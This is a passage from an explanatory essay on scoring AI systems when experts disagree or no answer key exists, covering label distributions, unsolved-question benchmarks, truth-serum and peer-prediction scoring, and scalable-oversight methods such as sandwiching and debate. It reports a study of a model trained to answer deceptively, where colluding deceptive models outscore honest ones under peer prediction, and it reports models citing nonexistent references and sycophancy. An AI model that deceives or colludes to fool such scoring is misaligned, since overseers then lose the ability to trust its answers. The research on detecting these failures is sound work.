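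The contest also measured first impressions, since it used only the first round of labels from the dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. In the original dataset's second round, annotators reviewed every label and its explanation to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. Some of the disagreement that teams had to predict may therefore have been mistakes the annotators would have withdrawn. A label distribution for an unresolved case should record how experts divide after they have investigated it.

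### Using disagreement to rank systems

Disagreement can also help test builders decide how much to trust each rater. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every AI answer has a hidden true quality, such as wrong, partly correct or correct. Its method estimates how strict and how reliable each rater is, then calculates the probability of each quality level. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 20% chance of being wrong earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65 of a point.

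The aim is a ranking that doesn't depend on which annotators took part. Bonagiri and colleagues tested this by repeatedly leaving out some of the annotators from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers on which annotators often disagree. The typical variation in a chatbot's rank fell from 0.259 places with majority votes to 0.197 with their method. Dawid–Skene, a related method from 1979, achieved more than half of that reduction, at 0.223. With all annotators included, majority voting and the new method ranked the six chatbots in the same order.

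On 39 medical summaries rated by two experts, the new method was slightly less stable than majority voting. Its results varied by 0.587 places, compared with 0.503 for majority voting. Two experts provide little data for the method to learn from, and tests that rely on experts are often small.

The method's assumption of a hidden true quality is reasonable for a factual question that nobody has settled, but not for a dispute about values. Even on factual questions, the method rates annotators largely by how well they agree with one another, so an expert who is right when everyone else is wrong will look unreliable.

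### Why ordinary calibration fails when people disagree

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is correct. A well-calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it gives answers with 90% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps. The result is called the expected calibration error.

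Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that this measure is misleading when the answer key is a majority vote. They imagine an ideal forecaster whose probabilities match the split in human answers on every ChaosNLI example. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But because people disagree, its average confidence is about 75%, and the difference counts as error.

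They compared this forecaster with RoBERTa, an older language model, on the part of ChaosNLI drawn from image captions:

| Forecaster | Expected calibration error | Average total variation from human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal forecaster | 0.25 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after recalibration | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The forecaster that predicts everyone's judgements correctly scores worst of the three on the usual measure. Recalibration, a standard technique that compresses the model's range of probabilities, almost eliminated RoBERTa's calibration error but brought its predictions only slightly closer to human opinion. It reduced the number of both very bad and nearly perfect predictions.

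Baan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the system with the human votes on each example. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per example, so the problem that total variation has with small panels is minor there. They also suggest a realistic target, the distance between the votes of 20 randomly sampled people and the full 100. RoBERTa fell far short of it, even after recalibration.

Their argument depends on there being no correct answer beyond what people say. That is plausible for many questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but less so for skin lesions. If later biopsies confirmed the majority diagnosis every time, a system that gave it only 75% confidence really would be underconfident. The usual measure is misleading only when the answer key records the more popular opinion rather than the ground truth.

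### When an expert would accept more than one answer

A label distribution can also hide whether raters actually disagree. Suppose half the raters label a comment toxic and half label it not toxic. Each half may be certain of its answer, or all the raters may think either answer is reasonable and have simply picked one.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, each answer would get 50% support from the raters with firm views and 100% from the undecided raters. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can recover this information from forced choices, even if the raters never make mistakes. A "maybe" option also works, as long as the instructions tell raters to use it whenever they find both answers reasonable.

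When developers choose an AI judge to rate other systems' outputs in place of people, they normally pick the one that agrees most often with human labels. But people and AI judges may lean in different directions when forced to choose between two reasonable answers, so the judge that best matches people on those choices may not be the best judge overall.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial models and a dataset of online comments. The people who labelled it had made forced choices, and the available data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knows how many of those raters would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried a range of assumptions. They then checked how often each AI judge would make the same decision as the human raters about whether to block a comment:

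| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen by match with the majority | Judge chosen by distance from the sets of reasonable answers | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 96% | 100% |

At 30%, the usual way of choosing a judge gives a result about a third worse than the best available, which is consistent with the paper's headline figure of 34%. But if few raters would have accepted "toxic", the usual method picks the best judge and the alternative picks a very poor one. The order of the distributions in the KL divergence matters just as much. At 0%, one order leads to the 61% judge and the other to the 6% judge.

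These results show that whether to score against sets of reasonable answers can depend on information that forced-choice data do not contain, which is a good reason to ask raters for that information directly. They don't show that scoring against such sets is always better. In simulations, asking clearer questions also saved money, because one rating per item with a "maybe" option worked as well as three without one.

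Experts on unresolved cases could use the same format, much as the dermatologists discussed earlier listed the conditions they considered possible. On a factual question, though, they would be marking the answers that the evidence doesn't rule out, and usually at most one of those is true. If the question is how warm a reply should sound, several answers can all be acceptable.

### What changes when a model trains on disagreement

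Developers can also use label distributions, often called soft labels, as training targets. If six of ten experts choose a diagnosis and the developer keeps only the majority label, training error keeps falling as the model's confidence in that diagnosis approaches 100%. With soft labels, the error is lowest when the model's confidence is 60%.

A developer can get this effect without having every expert label every item. Geng describes turning each distribution into several single-label examples, weighted by their shares. Similarly, if each X-ray gets one label from a randomly chosen expert, a model trained on enough similar X-rays with different labels will tend to learn how the experts split, which is information that a majority vote before training would remove.

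Soft labels can have benefits beyond predicting opinion. Peterson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10H distributions performed better on unfamiliar images and on images altered to mislead them. A photograph that confuses 50 people is usually blurred or atypical, so the votes contain information about the image. But a model trained on votes that reflect experts' shared misconceptions would learn those misconceptions as well.

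Chatbot developers face the same choice when they train reward models, which score replies and guide the chatbot's later training. Usually, people compare two replies, A and B, and the reward model learns scores r(A) and r(B) that satisfy:

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If six of ten people prefer A to B and all ten votes stay in the data, the best gap between the reward model's scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which reflects the split. If the developer keeps only the majority label, a larger gap always fits that comparison better. Other examples and limits on training stop the gap from growing forever, but the comparison itself contains no sign that people disagreed.

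*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that standard reward models failed to distinguish a unanimous preference from a majority among divided annotators. AI judges also tended to name a clear winner when people were divided. One remedy the paper explored is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply instead of a single number.

The spread of judgements is useful because an average gap of 0.41 between A and B can mean different things. Everyone might find A very slightly better, or 60% might strongly prefer A while 40% strongly prefer B. A developer could safely choose A in the first case, but in the second it might be better to ask the user what they want.

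Even if the reward model learned a split correctly, later training can also turn it into near-certainty. Developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, the chatbot that best balances the two multiplies its original odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's score minus B's and β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot originally gave both replies equally often, a β of 1 would make it choose A 60% of the time, matching the split, but a β of 0.1 would make it choose A 98% of the time. If A states a firm conclusion and B says the question is unsettled, a modest preference for firm answers could produce a chatbot that almost never expresses uncertainty.

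### Is the share of experts the probability of being right?

The main objection to using label distributions as an answer key is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. Suppose, for example, that experts answer a yes-or-no question, that each has a 60% chance of being right, that their errors are independent, and that both answers were equally likely at the start. If six of ten say yes, the odds in favour of yes are (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, so the probability is 69%. If 60 of 100 say yes, the share is still 60%, but the odds are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to one.

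Real experts often learned from the same textbooks and make the same mistakes, so the true probability could be much lower than the calculated one. A test builder who has only the votes can't tell how much lower.

The difference matters most when a system knows more than the experts. In the example with three diagnoses, suppose that the one expert in the minority is right, and that a system gives that diagnosis 99% and divides the rest equally between the other two. Its KL divergence from the panel is 3.9 nats, about four times that of the system that was overconfident about the majority's answer. A system confident in the correct answer would also score badly on the CTS bullet test discussed earlier, where only about a third of the answers were the correct elimination. Training on such scores would teach a system to give up correct answers that most experts miss.

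Defenders can reply that the score measures only how well a system predicts expert opinion, and that this is worth knowing. A hospital could use such predictions to decide which scans need a second reader, and a patient may want to know that another doctor would probably disagree with the diagnosis. The reply works only as long as nobody calls the score accuracy or uses it to claim that a system knows the answers to unresolved questions.

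*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers already confuse human disagreement with a system's own uncertainty. If a system gives every answer the same probability, it may be predicting that people will disagree, or it may be completely uncertain about the answer. The paper recommends using the system's probabilities to represent human opinion and estimating separately how likely the system is to be wrong.

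The objection is weaker when no single right answer exists, because there is no hidden truth for the experts to miss. Even then, an average can misrepresent the experts' views. In the mental health study described earlier, the average of the strict and the lenient psychiatrist's scores for boundaries matches neither one's view. Jafari and colleagues found that averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability for boundaries only from 0.09 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Keeping the whole distribution avoids the misleading average but doesn't show which standard led to which score.

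A 60–40 split also doesn't show why the experts disagreed, and the best answer to a user depends on the reason. A system could predict the split by learning that a certain type of case tends to divide people, without being able to explain why.

A distribution of expert judgements can replace the single correct answer when the aim is to predict what experts will say, but not when it is to find out what is true. For an unresolved question of fact, a test could ask the system for both the share of experts who would give each answer and the probability that each answer is correct. The test builder can score the predicted shares immediately, but can score the probabilities only if someone later establishes the truth.

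## What can be scored when there is no answer key at all?

Unresolved cases have no labels to compare a system's answers with, but researchers have found several ways to score those answers. Most of these methods still require a true answer to exist, even if nobody knows it.

| Method | What the score measures | Must a true answer exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed scoring | Whether people later confirm the answer | Yes, and someone must be able to find it |
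| Ruling out options | Accuracy, estimated from answers that experts can exclude | Yes, exactly one per question |
| Bayesian truth serum | Whether an answer is more common than people expected | No |
| Reciprocal scoring | How well forecasters predict another group's forecasts | Not to calculate the score, but the forecasts have to be about something |
| Peer prediction | How much one AI model's answer helps to predict another's | Not to calculate the score, but yes to call it accuracy |
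| Consistency checks | Whether a system contradicts itself | Yes, exactly one of two opposite statements must be true |
| Critique-based benchmarks | Whether critics can demonstrate an error | Not a single one, but errors must be provable |

### Waiting for someone to check the answer

The simplest approach is to collect a system's answers now and score them once somebody can. UQ, short for "Unsolved Questions", does this with 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites and narrowed them down in three steps:

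1. Automatic rules kept questions that were at least two years old, had no answers at all and had attracted enough views and votes. This left 33,916.
2. One language model, GPT-4o, tried to answer each question. A second, o4-mini, then judged whether the question was clear, solvable in principle and objective. It also had to put the chance that GPT-4o's answer was correct at 40% or less, and the chance that an expert could solve the question at 70% or less. This left 7,685.
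3. Human reviewers removed duplicates, trivial questions and other unsuitable ones, and chose the final 500.

Many of these questions don't count as unresolved in the sense used here. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some may be open only because they received little attention, and a few hundred page views don't show that anyone investigated a question. The second step also removes questions without an objective answer, so UQ contains few disputes about standards or values.

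Experts take a long time to check answers to questions that have no answer key, so AI validators screen the answers first. The standard validator checks whether the answer fits the question, then looks for errors of fact and logic, then judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers tested the validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that has an answer key.

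The most precise validator combined two models and classified 85.4% of the 500 answers correctly. The published figures imply that only 65 of the answers were correct, so rejecting all of them would have scored higher, at 87%. This validator accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and rejected the other 49 correct answers. The standard validator used a single model, and about 31% of the answers it accepted were correct.

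When UQ came out in August 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, passed the standard validator on 75 of the 500 questions, or 15%. Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. Human reviewers checked 91 of these questions and confirmed answers to ten. That probably understates the share of correct answers. It is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so reviewers finished checking more of the wrong ones. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references, which the validator had missed.

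Validators don't rank models reliably either. In the tests with known answers, the order of five models changed erratically from one validator to another, and simple validators overrated answers from their own model or its relatives. Nie and colleagues therefore rank models only by answers that people have confirmed. In June 2026 the leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still showed ten solved questions. The validator had passed 88 of GPT-5's answers, more than any other model's, but none were confirmed. The leaderboard doesn't show whether reviewers rejected those answers or never reviewed them.

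The leaderboard also listed only nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have since settled many long-open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A set of unsolved questions like UQ can therefore shrink quickly, since 395 of its questions come from a science category that includes mathematics.

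UQ can replace solved questions with others from its pool of more than 7,000 candidates, but then scores from different years are not comparable. The remaining questions are those that earlier systems failed to solve, so a newer and better system could get a lower score. A test builder can avoid this by keeping the original set and reporting how many of its questions each system had solved by a given date.

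A mathematical proof can be checked without an answer key. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such checking. For those papers, an expert only has to confirm that the code states the original problem correctly. History and medicine have no equivalent check. Delayed scoring is also little help when the evidence is gone, so a system's answer about the King bullet would probably never be scored.

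### Asking experts what the answer is not

Experts who can't name the right answer can sometimes rule out a wrong one. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can rule out cardiovascular disease. They call this judgement a complementary label and show how to estimate a system's accuracy from many such labels.

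Suppose each question has K options, exactly one of which is correct, and each option has its own specialist. For each question, the test builder picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is the answer. If the specialist says yes, the question has an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, that option is excluded, and each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be the excluded one.

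Let A be the system's accuracy and h the rate at which it picks an excluded option. When the system is right, it never picks the excluded option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the excluded one is 1/(K − 1). Therefore:

h = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1)h

With four options, a system that picks the excluded option 10% of the time (h = 0.10) has an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. This is lower than the 90% rate at which it avoids the excluded option, because each exclusion covers only one of the three wrong options and so misses most wrong answers.

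An exclusion, which rules out one wrong option, contains less information than a full label. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n full labels takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. If a system is 70% accurate on four-option questions, a test builder needs 386 exclusions to match 100 full labels. With only 100 exclusions, the accuracy estimate would have a standard error of nine percentage points. If the system is 20% accurate on 16-option questions, matching 100 full labels takes 7,100 exclusions.

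The researchers tested the method on existing benchmarks. When a model sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, its estimated accuracy was 68.8% using exclusions and 70.4% using ordinary labels. When it sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the estimates were 10.8% and 19.4%, respectively, both with wide margins of error. The researchers generated the exclusions from the known answers, without involving specialists, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real experts can reliably exclude options on cases they can't solve.

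Real experts may also find some options much easier to exclude than others. Imagine a system that is right 70% of the time and never chooses the least plausible option. If experts can confidently exclude only that option, h will be zero and the formula will give an accuracy of 100%. The random choice of specialist prevents this only if every specialist can give a definite answer when asked. On unresolved cases, some would have to say they don't know, and the remaining exclusions would no longer be spread evenly. Yin and colleagues point to versions of the method for biased and noisy exclusions, but a test builder would need to know how large the bias is.

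The method can't help with yes-or-no questions, because excluding one answer would settle the case. If examiners could have ruled out that Ray's rifle fired the King bullet, their answer would have been no. The method could help if police had ten candidate rifles and examiners could eliminate six of them. Yin and colleagues note that exclusions, like ordinary labels, can't be reliable when the boundary of the right answer is ambiguous. In the sentence about Berlin, for example, an annotator has no good reason to exclude either "place" or "organisation".

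### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many other people will give each answer. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* lists medical diagnosis, chess and political forecasting among its applications. The main part of the score, the information score, is:

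ln(actual share who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

An answer's predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than predicted and a negative score if it is less common. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

This can favour a knowledgeable minority. Suppose 30% of doctors recognise a rare disease, but doctors predicted on average that only 10% would, partly because those who had never heard of it didn't expect anyone to name it. The correct diagnosis then scores ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1, although a majority vote would have rejected it.

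The method rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. A doctor who sees signs of a disease has reason to believe that other doctors will see them too, and so expects the diagnosis to be more common than a doctor who sees no signs would expect. The doctor's honest answer therefore has the best expected score. The proof requires everyone to start from the same background beliefs and to expect the others to be honest.

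But an honest answer can still be wrong. In the CTS bullet test described earlier, a different gun had fired the three difficult bullets, yet examiners made far more false identifications than anyone expected. Nobody asked them to predict their colleagues' answers, so the predictions in this table are invented:

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (wrong) | 5% | 19.2% | 1.3 |
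| Elimination (right) | 40% | 32.4% | −0.2 |
| Inconclusive | 55% | 48.5% | −0.1 |

The wrong answer gets by far the best score because the mistake was more common than people thought. The examiners score well for a shared error under the same calculation that rewarded the doctors for rare knowledge, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone which has happened.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) turns the method into a training reward that discourages language models from telling users what they want to hear. The paper also describes two conditions, identified by Prelec, under which honest answers lose most of their advantage. Either people already know how common each answer is, or they give the same answer for different reasons. The second is likely in unresolved cases, where one expert may say "unsettled" because a scan is missing and another because the diagnostic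 criteria are vague.

Unlike delayed scoring and exclusions, the truth serum can be used even when no true answer exists. Prelec designed it for subjective data. It could encourage the psychiatrists in the mental health study to report the standards they really hold, but it couldn't show which of those standards an AI system should meet.

### Predicting another group's forecasts

It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy on questions such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, because the answer will arrive too late. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good track records into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer well, the best way to predict its median is to work out the true answer.

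Karger and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning forecasters to different scoring methods on questions whose answers became known later. Forecasters scored against the other group's forecasts were about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both were more accurate than a control group scored on neither. In a second study, top forecasters used the method to estimate how 13 government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The forecasters largely agreed with one another, and the researchers argue that the forecasters' recommendations hold up in hindsight.

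The first study is good evidence that this kind of reward can motivate people to forecast carefully, but it is weaker evidence for questions that will never have a known answer. On ordinary questions, forecasters have learned from past results whose judgement to trust, but nobody has a track record of predicting deaths over a century.

Karger and colleagues also show how the method could fail. If three forecasters each win a prize only when they all give the same number of pandemic deaths, they could answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three answer 0, none can gain by changing to a better answer on their own, because that would lose the prize. Their solution is to include at least one forecaster who the others know is conscientious. If that person will always do the modelling, the others have to do it too.

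Forecasters might also ignore private information because the other group doesn't have it. Large groups reduce this risk. If each of 50 people in the other group independently has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A bias that both groups share is harder to fix, because a forecaster who notices it can earn more by copying it than by correcting it. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records should not expect one another to be biased. That is more plausible for elections than for unprecedented events.

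Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival. The choice of groups would matter, as the exchange on AI risk described earlier shows. If the worried experts and the sceptics had to predict each other's median, a sceptic could win by answering 20%, the worried group's figure, without changing their mind. The score would then measure how well the sceptic understands the opposing view, which is useful but is not a forecast. Assigning people to the groups at random would avoid this problem, though the reward would still pull everyone towards the overall median.

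### Scoring AI models against one another

AI models can also serve as one another's peers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small language model to predict what model B will answer, first without and then with model A's answer. Model A's score is:

ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

If the small model gives B's answer a probability of 20% at first and 50% after reading A's answer, A's score is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. The idea is that an honest and informative answer reveals something about the question, which makes other answers easier to predict. A model that solves a tricky problem may also reveal where others will go wrong, so its answer can score well even when theirs differ.

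In one experiment, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it with a peer prediction reward that used a model about one-sixtieth its size, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Having a model judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

In tests where models of one type answered both honestly and deceptively, a smaller predictor often told honest answers from deceptive ones better than a larger predictor did. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answer it has read, and a misleading answer worsens its prediction more. This makes the method attractive for overseeing strong models, but it worked much better in some subjects than others. Across areas of mathematics, average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with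 accuracy. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so models tended to score higher in areas where they were less accurate.

The theoretical guarantee is also limited to cases where the models share background beliefs or the pool of models is large and diverse. It covers one deceptive model among honest ones, but not collusion. In one test with four models, honest answers scored higher when only one model was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor in the same setting, honest answers usually still scored higher. Nobody using the method on unresolved cases could check which of these situations they were in.

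Models can make the same mistakes without coordinating. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was often wrong even when a model had the right answer.

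Similarly, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors on estimation questions had an average correlation of 0.83. A few extreme questions inflated this figure, but it was still about 0.65 with more robust measures. If most models share a misconception, an answer that repeats it will often help predict the others' answers and so earn a good score. These studies could detect the problem because their settled questions had an answer key.

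### Catching contradictions

A system that agrees with two incompatible statements must be wrong about at least one of them, and a test builder can detect the error without knowing which statement is false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply this to pairs of AI models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, since developers often use one model to check another. They give both models a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same error.

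If two models both accept the false claim in a pair and reject the true one, their answers look exactly like those of two models that are right. The paper gives an example with 100 pairs of claims, in which two models both accept the false claim ten times. In six of those cases they also accept the true one, so the contradiction exposes the error. The other four errors can't be detected from the answers.

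Gorbett and colleagues ran this check on 15 models and then used answer keys to see how much it missed. Across three datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false. Contradictions alone could prove lower bounds of only 2% to 11%. Pairing models from different developers made little difference to how often they shared an error.

Contradictions between answers set a lower limit on the error rate, but they can't set a useful upper limit without labels. Gorbett and colleagues prove that two models could be wrong about everything they agree on, however consistent they are. Checking for contradictions may also become less useful as systems improve, because developers can train a model to be consistent without making it more accurate.

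A test builder could still use this method on the King bullet. If a system says in one conversation that Ray's rifle fired the bullet and in another that a different gun did, a grader can detect the mistake without new evidence. Likewise, if the system gives the first claim a 70% chance and the second a 60% chance, at least one figure is wrong. But a system that always answers "unsettled" will never contradict itself, so it passes whether or not it has looked at the evidence.

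The statements in each pair have to contradict each other. Someone who accepts both that "Berlin" in the example sentence is a place and that it is an organisation may just be using both readings. Similarly, a system can call an AI reply acceptable by one psychiatrist's standard and unacceptable by another's without contradicting itself. Before writing such pairs, a test builder has to specify what the words mean and which standard applies.

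### Looking for an error that someone can prove

Critics can also look for demonstrable errors other than contradictions. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a test for problems too hard for people to solve or check in full. AI models write the questions, answer one another's questions and criticise the answers. An answer counts as correct if no critic can prove a specific error in it, for example by giving a counterexample or pointing to a step that doesn't follow. Checking a claimed error is often much easier than checking a whole proof.

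One study tested this approach with eight models and 352 mathematics questions. A question was included only if the answer from the model that wrote it had survived criticism from all the other models. When a critic claimed an answer contained an error, the two models could debate the claim before other models judged it. If the judges disagreed, the claim went to people with a master's or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, who spent about 90 hours in total reviewing such claims.

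The resulting ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with rankings from three mathematics competitions. It barely changed when AI models replaced humans as judges, even when the judge was GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model at answering the questions. This supports the claim that recognising a specific error can be easier than avoiding one, at least in mathematics.

An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong, as Marro and colleagues acknowledge. One check is to look for contradictions between surviving answers to the same question. An AI classifier found them in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or about 4%, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The share was between 14% and 18% in pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% in pairs of leading models. The lower figure could mean that the leading models' surviving answers are nearly always right, or that these models tend to make the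 same mistakes, which neither the critics nor this comparison would find.

The researchers also drop an answer from the ranking if the human judges can't decide whether a criticism of it is valid, much as other test builders delete items on which experts disagree. This makes sense for comparing mathematical skill, but someone studying unresolved cases would want to keep a record of them.

Critics could still be useful on unresolved cases outside mathematics, because the facts around an open question are often settled. A critic could point out errors in an answer about the King bullet, such as the wrong calibre or a false claim that the House panel identified the rifle. Critics could also look for false references like those in the UQ answers, since checking whether a source exists takes minutes. A system that passed these checks might still be wrong about the rifle, but the test builder would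 know that it had not invented evidence for its view.

Marro and colleagues leave open whether the method could work for ethics, policy or other subjects where people dispute what counts as correct. A critic can show that an argument about a mental health reply misquotes the reply or applies its own standard inconsistently. But if the critic's only complaint is that the standard is too lenient, no counterexample can prove the complaint, so the judges would have to take a side in the original dispute.

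## Do proposals for overseeing stronger AI systems need cases to be settled in the end?

Developers want to supervise AI systems even on questions that people can't answer. Methods for doing this are called scalable oversight, and many of them help a weaker judge, such as a person or a less capable model, evaluate a stronger system's answers. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on questions with an answer key. The key may only make testing easier, or the methods themselves may depend on questions that someone can settle.

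Which of these is true depends on three assumptions that are easy to confuse:

1. A true answer exists.
2. An expert or a reliable record can supply that answer when researchers test the method.
3. A judge with enough help would reach the answer.

The King bullet meets only the first condition. An open conjecture in mathematics would also meet the third if an AI system found a proof that the judge could check. The psychiatrists' dispute about how clearly an AI system should state its limits meets none of them unless someone chooses a standard.

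Four methods rely on these assumptions to different degrees. Sandwiching tests whether non-experts with AI help can match experts. In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, usually for opposing answers. Easy-to-hard training uses easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the model will then answer hard ones truthfully. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get truthful answers from a model without using any known answers.

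| Method | Must a true answer exist? | Must someone be able to supply it? | Must an assisted judge reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Not strictly, because the target is the experts' judgement | In experiments, though the aim is to do without experts | The experiments test this |
| Debate | Yes in the mathematical results, but not in the full proposal | Only in experiments | Yes in theory, unless the judge accepts that the question is too hard |
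| Easy-to-hard training | Yes in theory | For easy questions, always; for hard ones, only in experiments | No, because nobody judges the hard questions |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Yes in theory | Only in experiments | No |

### Experts as a temporary reference

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed choosing tasks on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For example, a model might know more medicine than most laypeople but less than doctors. The laypeople try to get good medical advice from the model without help from doctors, and the doctors then check how well they did.

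Sandwiching uses experts as an answer key, which will not be available later. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) allows experts to take part only at the end of each round. If the research succeeds, overseers will trust the method enough to use it without experts, including on tasks where AI systems outperform every expert. Sandwiching therefore needs the second assumption only during development.

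Cotra's proposal does need experts who agree, or at least a rule for combining their views. One commenter on Cotra's post said that people disagree little about the standards for judging medical advice, so such tests would miss harder problems about what is good. But experts can disagree even about medical advice, as the HealthBench physicians did, or about AI safety proposals, as the TASTE researchers did. With a panel like that, the non-experts could pass or fail depending on who checked their work.

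Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using questions that already had labels, instead of using experts. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story too long to read in the time allowed. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored without help.

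Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the assistant on the rest. On settled questions, that strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the assistant alone, but on a question that nobody can answer, it means trusting the assistant.

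### Where a debate comes to an end

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. They hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the human judge could learn the truth about questions far too complicated to work through alone.

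Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 170, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits it in two and says how many primes are in each part, and they repeat the process. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime.

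Irving and colleagues generalise this by modelling the judge as an efficient algorithm that labels a statement true or false. They prove that debate with perfect play can then solve any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe includes far more problems than the judge could solve or check alone. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later proved that, under certain protocols, the debater arguing for the correct answer can always expect a larger reward than its opponent. Both results assume that a correct answer exists.

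They also assume that the argument ends at a question the judge can answer correctly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes debate as reducing a hard question to disagreements that a computationally limited judge can resolve. A debate about the King bullet would come down to whether the marks on a broken bullet match those on a test shot. Five leading examiners could not decide that, and splitting the question into smaller ones would not restore the missing marks. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a tossed coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals it.

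When a question is one of value, the judge's own preferences can sometimes settle it. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, and they debate until neither can change the human judge's mind. No fact makes either place the right choice for everyone, but the judge is the one taking the holiday. The judge's preferences can't settle the psychiatrists' dispute in the same way, because the winner would depend on whether a strict or a lenient psychiatrist was judging.

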